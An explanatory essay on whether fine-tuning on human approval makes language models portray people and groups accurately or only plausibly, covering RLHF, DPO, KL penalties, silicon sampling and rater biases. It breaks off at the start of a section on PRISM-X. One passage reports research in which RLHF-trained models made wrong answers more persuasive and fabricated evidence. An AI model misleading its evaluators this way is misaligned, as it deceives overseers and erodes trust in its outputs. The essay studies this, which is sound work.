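# Does Fine-Tuning on Human Approval Give Language Models Accurate Personas or Only Plausible Ones?

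## How fine-tuning on approval works, and what an accurate persona would be

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies sell these models mostly as assistants, but people also ask them to answer as someone else, such as a voter, a shopper or a fictional character, based on a description the user provides. Most models used this way have had extra training on human judgements of which answers are better. Critics suspect that this training rewards portrayals that people find convincing, whether or not the real person or group would say anything similar.

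That suspicion includes two claims, that models trained this way portray people inaccurately and that training on approval causes the inaccuracy. Comparing the models' portrayals with real people can settle the first claim. The second is harder to settle because the same models also go through several other kinds of training.

### From text prediction to a tuned model

A developer first trains a model on trillions of words and word fragments, most of them from the internet, adjusting it to give more probability to whatever came next in the text. The result is a base model. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, describe base models as well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the statistics of the text they learnt from. That appeals to anyone who wants to reproduce the spread of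 opinion in a population, although the people who write on the internet are a skewed sample of any population.

Base models are awkward to use. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's output names George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, and later includes executive orders and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which started from the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which means all training after the base model. A model that has been through post-training is a tuned model.

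The classic recipe for post-training comes from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. At this stage the model is still trained to predict the next word, but on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. Developers often include refusals among the examples so that the model learns to decline unsafe or offensive requests.

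Next the contractors acted as raters, ranking several answers the model had written to the same prompt. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But raters only compare the answers with one another, and as Lambert points out, the one they prefer is often incorrect. Even if every answer is wrong, the rater's pick still goes into the data.

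Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a second model to their choices. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the choices as follows:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

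Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them. If one answer leads by one point, about 73% of raters should prefer it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% should. The score only predicts which answers raters will choose, so it rises with whatever they favour, whether that is correctness or a confident tone.

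Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Together with the rating stage, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left to itself the process would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those that raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

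$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, ordinarily the model as it stood after the imitation stage. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that movement. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model and limits how much it can change to increase the reward. The penalty matters for personas because it also preserves variety. Without it, a model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

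Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The best attainable model under this trade-off has an exact formula, and by rearranging it they removed the need for a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. For each preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

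The difference inside the brackets replaces the difference in reward. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. It is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less compute, but it has the same objective and uses the same kind of data, so any worry about training on approval also applies to DPO.

### What else goes into post-training

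In early 2023 people could use "RLHF" loosely for all of post-training, but that usage is now misleading. The fully open recipe for Tülu 3, from 2024, uses about a million example answers, mostly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. A program can mark these answers, for instance by comparing them with the known solution to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied far more on rewards from such checks and added preference-based reward models near the end. Lambert describes more elaborate recipes for 2026 models, in which developers train separate specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge their skills into one model.

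The judge is often a machine as well. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. A newer variant gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and adds up the scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as forms of the same kind of training. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it aimed post-training at the values in its written constitution, and that crowd workers still help through "preference selection".

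Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but a lot of bias. For example, forty human raters may each have a different idea of how a farmer talks, but a single AI judge with a fixed idea would presumably apply it in every comparison.

When a tuned model portrays people less accurately than its base model does, the cause could be the example answers, the refusals, the raters, the AI judge or the mathematics problems. We cannot identify which by comparing only the base model and the final tuned model.

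### Persona prompts and their uses

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a stated person, group member or character. Lambert gives the example of a user who begins a request for an email with "Acting as a burnt out employee". The prompt leaves the model's weights, its internal numbers, unchanged, whereas in character training a developer alters them to give the assistant a stable personality of its own. A tuned model therefore already has a default character, which it has to depart from when it receives a persona prompt.

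In research, the prompt usually lists demographic facts. Some prompts are instructions, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Others are text for the model to continue. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories covering ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. Each backstory stopped where the speaker was about to list four words for supporters of a party. When the speaker was a young, white, upper-class man and a strong Republican, the model described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist.

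Argyle and colleagues built one such backstory for each real participant in several large American surveys and called the result a silicon sample. Survey researchers use silicon samples to estimate opinion and to try out questionnaires before paying for fieldwork, and market researchers use them to test products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a project by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that covered 57 surveys on ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses for comparison. The simulated shoppers ranked the ideas by intention to buy at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. AI developers can use personas to generate training data, or to simulate users and test how an assistant responds, for example to somebody in distress. Many people also want a character to role-play with.

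A story character only has to be plausible, meaning that the reader finds it convincing for the identity it claims. But a survey researcher needs accurate answers, and accuracy can be defined in more than one way.

### Three standards of accuracy

The strictest standard requires a persona's answers to match those that a particular, named person gave. Anthis and colleagues report a study by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 Americans from interview transcripts. The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This figure is relative to the participants' consistency, so if they repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulations would have got about 68% right. The result is still strong, but it depended on interviewing each person for one to two hours.

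Models do much worse when given only a list of attributes. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the matching participant's, and GPT-5-mini's had 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The same answers correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer for somebody with that profile. Real people's answers correlate only 0.44 with that typical answer, because a profile accounts for just 19% of the variation in what they say (the square root of 0.19 is 0.44). Even an ideal guesser working from the profile alone could therefore hardly exceed 0.44 for individuals, so the limits of the profile explain some of the models' shortfall, but not all of it.

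Under a group standard, a persona is accurate if the model, playing many members of a group, reproduces the group's spread of answers, even if it doesn't match each member's. The idea goes back to Argyle and colleagues, who named it algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which "patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" in a model accurately mirror those in a range of human subgroups, and they state that it does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. The definition covers more than the share of a group that gives each answer. A model could get the shares of churchgoers and Republicans right and still be wrong about how many churchgoers are Republicans.

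Researchers still use the term as a standard. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies it to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and finds that samples generated by two methods both "diverge meaningfully" from the human samples.

For free text, the model should sound like members of the group speaking for themselves, not like an outsider's idea of them. Anthis and colleagues illustrate this distinction with national stereotypes. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, a good simulation of English people will repeat the mistake, but it should not misrepresent what the English think. Checking this takes text that members of the group wrote, and preferably text that outsiders wrote about them, because a caricature can resemble both.

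A test meant to measure accuracy can easily measure plausibility instead. Two of the four criteria that Argyle and colleagues set for algorithmic fidelity depend on readers, who should be unable to tell the model's text from human text and able to infer the speaker's background from it. To test the first, 2,873 people read four-word lists by GPT-3 and by survey participants. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human, so GPT-3's lists were convincing. But the readers did not know the writers, so they could not check whether the lists were accurate, and exaggerated stereotypes would have made a writer's party easier to guess. Evidence of accuracy has to come from the criterion that compares patterns in the model's answers with patterns in human data.

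A small example shows how far the standards can diverge. Suppose that 100 members of a group answer a yes-or-no question, and 55 say yes and 45 say no. A model plays each of them in turn and says yes all 100 times. Every one of those answers is plausible, since yes is what most of the group thinks. To compare the two distributions, researchers can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

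$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1.00 - 0.55| + |0.00 - 0.45|\big) = 0.45$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A value of 0.45 means that 45 of the model's 100 answers would have to change before its totals matched the group's. (The model here answers as one member at a time, or emulation; asking it outright for the group's percentages, or estimation, is a different task.)

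The same model does rather well by the individual standard, getting 55 out of 100 people right. A second model that answered yes at random 55% of the time would match the group's split almost perfectly but get only about 50 or 51 individuals right ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$). Scoring the two models on individual answers alone would therefore favor the first, even though its predictions leave out the minority.

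An assistant may be right to give the same answer every time. Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. Lyman and colleagues consider the needs of social scientists, who are helped by a model that faithfully reproduces people's misinformed and prejudiced thinking. A model that simulates a population in which half hold the misconception should assert it about half the time.

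## The argument that approval does not reward accuracy

Critics can start from a description in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), though he did not offer it as a criticism. He wanted to discourage readers from crediting language models with beliefs. When somebody gives a base model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he writes, the real question is which words are most likely to come next in human text. Training on raters' preferences changes the question slightly, to which "words that users and raters would most approve of" are likely to come next.

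His example is an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom different parts of the public love and hate in equal measure. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. If the developer told raters to favour politically neutral answers, the tuned model would produce neither, and might offer "a well-known politician" instead. That is a sensible reply from an assistant, but it doesn't represent the public accurately, because hardly anyone in either camp would describe him that way.

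Shanahan calls the tuned model a slightly skewed model of human text. For persona prompts, the direction and size of the skew matter. When a prompt tells a tuned model to answer as a 60-year-old dairy farmer, the model gives a likely answer from among those that raters would approve of for a farmer. Critics argue that nothing in the training ties that answer to what farmers say.

### From approval to plausibility

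According to this argument, training makes the model produce more of what raters prefer. Raters seldom know what the person or group the model is imitating would say, so they reward answers that seem right to them. The model therefore learns to give answers that seem right.

Training on human approval is meant to produce what raters prefer, but raters may not know the people a persona represents. The contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money Ouyang and colleagues sent most comparisons to only one contractor each. They generally told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. That instruction works for a question about tax law, because people tend to know when they don't understand the subject, but a rater with a vivid but mistaken idea of how Nigerian pastors talk has no reason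 to skip a task that involves one.

Raters who do not know which answer is accurate still have to pick one, and recent work suggests how they choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why tuned models repeat themselves, raters systematically favour familiar text. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a method for evaluating empathy towards particular personas, raters who had to judge as an unfamiliar character, such as an elite climber, relied on stereotypes.

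The argument requires only that training pushes towards the plausible answer where it differs from the accurate one. The preferred answer may still be right, because a stereotype can be accurate and familiar phrasing may be just what the person would have used.

### Raters judge one answer at a time

Even raters who know a group perfectly see only one or two answers at a time, and a group's spread of opinion shows only across many answers. If a group splits 55 to 45 between yes and no, a rater who sees a single yes cannot tell whether the model gives that answer 55 times in a hundred or every time, so the reward cannot reflect the difference.

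Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, trace the problem to the training objective. Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action, although the model is also a distribution over texts. Without a KL penalty, the model therefore collapses onto the highest-scoring answer even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, a model that maximises reward without any penalty gives the more popular answer every time.

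### What training can do to a 60/40 split

With the usual penalty, and with the base model as the reference, the formula for the best attainable model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the values on the right still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Because $\beta$ divides the reward, a weak penalty (small $\beta$) magnifies small differences in reward.

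Suppose a group splits 60/40 between answers A and B, and a base model reproduces that split exactly. B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that about 55% of raters prefer B. Training multiplies the odds of B against A, which start at 40 to 60, or 0.67, by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises the odds to 4.9 and B's share to 83%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^4$, about 55, and B's share reaches 97%.

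| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that are B | Total variation distance from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.57 |

A narrow majority of raters can thus turn a minority view into a nearly unanimous one. If the raters had no preference between A and B, the factor would be 1 and the 60/40 split would not change.

The same formula shows which rewards would produce an accurate persona. With the rearrangement that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, it gives the reward needed for any distribution $q$ that a developer might want:

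$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Suppose the group splits 50/50 between A and B, but the base model gives 60/40. At $\beta = 0.1$, correcting this would require B's reward to exceed A's by about 0.04, which corresponds to 51% of raters preferring B. So a reward that corrects the error exists, but its size depends on the base model's error and on $\beta$, and a rater comparing two answers can see neither.

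Researchers disagree about the penalty's effect, though their views are compatible. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving variety that pure reward maximisation would destroy. They read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty for bias because it carries the reference model's leanings into the result. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame it for giving majority opinions too much weight. A penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, but it also multiplies the base model's leaning by the raters' leaning. If raters in the example preferred A, the majority answer, by 0.2, A's share would rise from 60% to 92% at $\beta = 0.1$.

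Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that directly rewards variety, so that the best attainable model matches the split among raters. With Llama-2-7B, their method reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. But the raters' split is the wrong target for personas. In the example, the model would answer B 55% of the time because 55% of raters prefer it, although only 40% of the group would choose it.

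Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that such mathematical limits only suggest what happens in practice, and that explicit penalties often have little effect beyond that of stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. The percentages above therefore indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in any particular model.

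### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

Explanations of lost variety often rely on the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution $p$ and the model $\pi$ depends on its direction. The forward version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the target's answers. It becomes very large if the model almost never gives an answer that is common in the target, so minimising it, called mass-covering training, makes the model spread out to cover the whole target. The reverse version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, averages over the model's own answers. It heavily penalises answers that are rare in the target but penalises leaving out common ones much less. Minimising it is called mode-seeking training because a model that cannot match the whole target may settle on one of its peaks, or modes. Lambert explains that imitation of examples minimises the forward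 version, and reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the reverse one.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show that a forward penalty need not preserve variety, because the shape of the target matters more. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty moves the model towards $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ has a single peak, a model that matches it perfectly does too. A weak penalty, such as $\beta = 0.001$, makes $\pi^*$ effectively a single answer wherever rewards differ. At that setting, a reward lead of just 0.01, which corresponds to 50.25% of raters preferring one answer to another, multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A forward penalty leads to a different target, but that target can also concentrate on one kind of answer. When the target is this concentrated, collapse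 is the correct solution to the problem the developer set, and a better algorithm would reach it more reliably.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. This would suit a persona if those proportions matched the group's, but equal rewards are probably rare if raters favour familiar wording. They propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives, until all good answers are equally likely. This helps a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules, but in the survey example it would turn a 60/40 split into 50/50 if both answers counted as good.

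Mass-covering training can also reduce variety. Imitation is mass-covering, but its training examples often include only one answer to a given prompt, and a model fits a single answer best by giving it all the probability. This may help explain a result from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026). In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they asked base and tuned models to draw 200 times from each of five stated distributions, such as a fair coin. For Mistral 7B, whose public descriptions mention imitation but no RLHF, the average total variation distance from the stated distribution rose from 0.20 before tuning to 0.45 after. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuning included RLHF, it rose from 0.19 to 0.34. A loss of variety after post-training is therefore not enough to show that training on approval caused it.

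### Replies to the argument

Some raters do know the group. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that raters can provide evidence of a community's views either by being good judges of what it thinks or by being a representative sample of it. A developer who wanted accurate personas could recruit either kind of rater, and might get fewer caricatures.

Better-informed raters would not fix the spread of answers, however, and could make it worse. Suppose raters know that A is the more common answer, so 90% of them choose it as the better portrayal. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of A rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Ignorant raters who disagree with one another would distort the spread less. Coyne suggests that a developer who wants to learn a community's standards should record the percentage of raters on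 each side instead of a majority verdict. But unless the developer asks raters the survey question itself, even a perfectly representative percentage measures which answer they prefer as a portrayal.

A more promising reply is that the persona is part of the prompt. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a blunt remark can score badly for an assistant and well for a drill sergeant. InstructGPT responded to instructions of this sort. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and much more when told to be toxic.

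Yet habits that raters reward in an assistant can carry over to situations where they are inappropriate. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The same model playing a drill sergeant would presumably hedge too, unless raters had judged enough similar characters to teach the reward model an exception. Training can also make explicit instructions less effective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report in *What Is Lost in Post-Training* that models trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement became worse at taking the other side on request.

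But without post-training, a model may not take up the persona at all. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories, whereas InstructGPT wrote about the frog. A model that ignores its persona cannot portray it accurately, so post-training could improve accuracy overall even while it reduces variety. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which compares model predictions with the answers of real groups, found that post-training helped models on questions where people mostly agree and hurt them on questions where people are divided. Post-training helps less when researchers write their personas as text to continue, as Argyle and colleagues did with their backstories, because a base model can handle such text without instructions.

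Convincing answers are often true, and Shanahan grants that human feedback can improve factual accuracy and reduce fabrication. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how closely approval matches the truth when evaluators are short of time. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with rewards from models of human judgement. They trained another small model to write programs, with rewards from two simple tests that imitated how people check code. Evaluators then had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

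Across three versions of the experiment, approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Wrong answers became more persuasive. In one version, evaluators accepted 41% of them before training and 65% afterwards. The trained model made up evidence for some of its arguments.

These evaluators could consult the passage or run the code, but someone rating a persona usually has no record of the real person to check. Approval should therefore be an even weaker guide to accuracy for personas. This extrapolates from results on facts and code, and only a comparison with real people's answers can confirm it.

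### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, the personas a tuned model produces for a group should vary less than the group's members do, and less than the personas its base model produces. The 60/40 example shows why this flattening could happen even if raters' preferences were weak.

Differences between groups could grow or shrink, depending on what raters reward. Suppose one group splits 60/40 in favour of A and another splits 40/60, a real gap of 20 points. If raters favour each group's more typical answer by 0.2, then at $\beta = 0.1$ A's share rises to 92% in the first group and falls to 8% in the second. The gap widens to 83 points, and the personas look like stereotypes. If raters instead prefer B by 0.2 in both groups, B's share rises to 83% in the first and 92% in the second, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. The prediction of stereotyped differences therefore assumes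 that raters adjust their expectations to the persona.

Views that raters disapprove of should become rarer or milder. If a fifth of a group holds such a view and raters mark it down by 0.2, its share falls to about 3% at $\beta = 0.1$. But training a model to refuse offensive requests could have the same effect, so softened views alone would not show that raters' preferences caused the change.

If the critics are right, training on approval should also make readers find the personas more convincing without making the answers match those of real people any better. This is the most direct test of the critics' charge, but it requires readers' judgements and human records for the same personas, both before and after training.

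Finally, the damage should grow with training pressure, which means more training steps or a smaller $\beta$. Dierking and colleagues find a pattern of this kind. But training may first improve the match. If a group splits 50/50 between A and B and the base model gives 60/40, a preference of 0.2 for B initially corrects the base model's error. The match becomes exact at a $\beta$ of about 0.49, and the model overshoots only at smaller values. An experiment that compared only the base and final models would miss this improvement.

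## What raters approve of, and whether they can recognise an accurate persona

Ignorance alone would not make raters reward the wrong persona. If raters who don't know a group chose at random, their choices would cancel out, and the few who do know it would decide which answer scored higher. For example, if 10% of raters always pick the accurate answer and the other 90% choose at random, the accurate answer wins 55% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is enough for fine-tuning to multiply the accurate answer's odds by about 7.

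The result reverses if the uninformed raters share a modest preference for the same inaccurate answer. That answer comes out ahead once they choose it in more than about 56% of comparisons. If they choose it 70% of the time, the accurate answer wins only 37% of all comparisons, and training divides its odds by about 200. The critics' case therefore depends on raters sharing a mistaken picture of the group, or at least a taste that favours the wrong answer.

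### Judging on behalf of somebody else

*EMPA* reports a small pilot in which raters judged an assistant's replies from a character's point of view. Each rater studied a card describing the character's worries, traits and state of mind, then scored every reply on whether they, as that person, would feel understood, accepted and helped. One of the project's cards describes Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam and cannot bear slogans about hard work paying off. A rater who missed her dislike of these slogans would probably score a cheerful reply far too high.

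The raters disagreed substantially, mainly because they struggled to take on unfamiliar characters. They struggled most with lives that few of them knew anything about, such as living with a rare disease, and with extreme dispositions such as profound self-loathing. In those cases, the researchers write, ratings turned into role-play driven by stereotypes. Raters' moods and personal tastes also influenced their scores, so the same rater's standards drifted over time. The researchers concluded that true labels would need raters who match each persona, which they considered rarely realistic, and they declined to treat the pilot's scores as ground truth.

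This evidence is weak. The researchers give no agreement figures and do not state how many raters took part, although they thank six people for annotation and human evaluation. The pilot also measured whether a reply would suit a character, which is only indirectly related to whether the character's own words are accurate.

A larger test produced much more agreement. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) recruited 80 people online and assigned each one of 20 invented Americans, so four people played each persona. They told participants that the person "may or may not actually exist". For each of ten questions, participants chose the answer they thought someone with those attributes would prefer, and justified the choice. Several language models did the same task.

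The researchers compared the choices using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

They report agreement values of 0.6 to 0.8 between GPT-4 and the human participants. If both answers were equally popular, GPT-4 and the participants would make the same choice in 80% to 90% of cases. Elsewhere, however, they describe GPT-4's agreement as lower than that of Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, so the figure for any single model is doubtful.

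The task may also have been easy. A language model had refined stock answers to suit each persona, so participants could agree by spotting the tailored one. In the project's main dataset, GPT-4 rewrote the answers and then, playing each persona, chose the version rewritten for that persona 96% of the time.

More importantly, the experiment measured whether imitators agree with one another. Castricato and colleagues took some attributes from census records of real people, but software filled in the rest, including personality scores and quirks. Nobody therefore has real answers from, for example, a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is extremely open, not very agreeable and fond of gardening. Imitators who share a stereotype of such a woman can agree as closely as people who know her, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

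According to Coyne, agreement between raters is a sensible check when a question has one right answer, but when the target is the range of views in a population, good raters may be right to disagree. Some developers check raters against "gold-standard" answers that the developers wrote, which makes sense if the raters' job is to extend the developers' judgement. For personas, that check would favour raters who share the developers' picture of a farmer or a pastor.

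The results of the two experiments are consistent if people share ideas about familiar types but have little idea what unfamiliar ones are like. Familiar types would then be the greater danger, because shared errors add up in training while scattered ones largely cancel. But the tasks differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence.

### What makes a persona believable

Designers use "persona" to mean a short profile of an imaginary user, which helps a team keep its customers in mind. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in human–computer interaction to write one profile each, and had GPT-4o write ten more. They recruited 54 people online, without requiring design experience, to read all 20 in random order. The readers didn't know which profiles GPT-4o had written. They rated each one on a seven-point scale for authorship, believability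 and other qualities, and explained their guesses about authorship.

On average, readers could tell the two sets apart, with a moderate effect size, but they found both equally believable ($p = 0.96$). They rated GPT-4o's profiles as clearer, more consistent, more positive and more informative, but also more stereotypical. Readers can apparently notice a stereotype and still find the person believable.

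In their comments, many readers who recognised GPT-4o's profiles pointed to vocabulary, such as "honed" and "deep-seated", or to hobbies that were too close to the character's job, like an interest in biographies of business leaders. They took weaknesses, emotional detail and a wary attitude to technology as signs of a human writer. GPT-4o's profiles could mislead them by including such details. One reader thought a human had written its profile of Nancy Jackson because of her passion for travel and cultural diversity. Readers also tended to treat consistency as a sign of a human writer, although on average they rated GPT-4o's profiles as more consistent.

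Stereotypes sometimes counted in a profile's favour. One reader thought that an older person who gardens and fears technology might be based on somebody real because the description was typical. Another found a character who plays Pokémon Go "a bit made up" because they thought nobody plays it any more. Any real group includes people with hobbies like that. A rater who marks down such a profile pushes the model towards the typical member, and one who rewards a flaw or an odd hobby teaches the model to add them. Neither kind of reward depends on what members of the group are like.

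The largest difference between the two sets was one that readers, who scored one profile at a time, had no way to record. GPT-4o's characters were between 27 and 50 years old, and all ten worked in technology, business or management. The specialists' characters ranged from 10 to 72 and included retirees, a firefighter, a gardener and somebody out of work. (GPT-4o had instructions to write "user personas" with an attitude to technology, which may have steered it towards office workers.)

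The specialists' profiles are not a standard of accuracy either. The specialists also invented their characters, seven of the ten were men, and half of the specialists had never made a persona before. Lazik and colleagues measured how believable the profiles were and whether raters could guess who wrote them, and believability was a poor guide even to authorship.

### Tastes that raters bring to any answer

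Some of what raters reward has little to do with the persona. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were persuaded by answers of the second kind.

The liking for familiar text that *Verbalized Sampling* reports is particularly relevant to personas, because it is a lean that raters share whatever they know about the group. One can write such a taste into the reward:

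$$r(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_0$ is the score that raters would otherwise give, and $\alpha$ is the strength of their liking for text that the base model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the best attainable model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

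Raising probabilities to a power above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Suppose a group splits 60/40 between two answers, the base model reproduces that split, and raters see no other difference between the answers. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, only 51% of raters prefer the common answer, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2 and the common answer's share rises to 69%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 at the same $\beta$, 53% of raters prefer the common answer and its share rises to 84%. The personas lose variety even though no rater has a mistaken belief about the group.

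The probability of a full sentence, though, depends heavily on its wording. A preference for familiar text might therefore do more to make personas talk alike than to change the opinions they express. To test this, a researcher would need to compare answers that express different opinions in equally familiar words.

Raters are also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets of human scores on safety-related and ordinary questions, and found that raters often scored similar prompts inconsistently. One of the datasets, PRISM, contains ratings of language models' replies by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The typical rater was routinely inconsistent, so developers could not fix the problem by removing a few careless people.

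Random inconsistency among raters only shrinks the reward gap between two answers. Inconsistency is harmful when an irrelevant cue, such as length, sways many raters in the same direction. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind a developer's data contain. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which reported no statistic on how well their raters agreed.

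### Raters who judge for themselves

A developer could spare raters from guessing about other people by asking them to judge only for themselves. A dairy farmer can say which answers he or she likes without relying on a stereotype of dairy farmers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach under near-ideal conditions in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to judge models trained on those participants' own earlier ratings.

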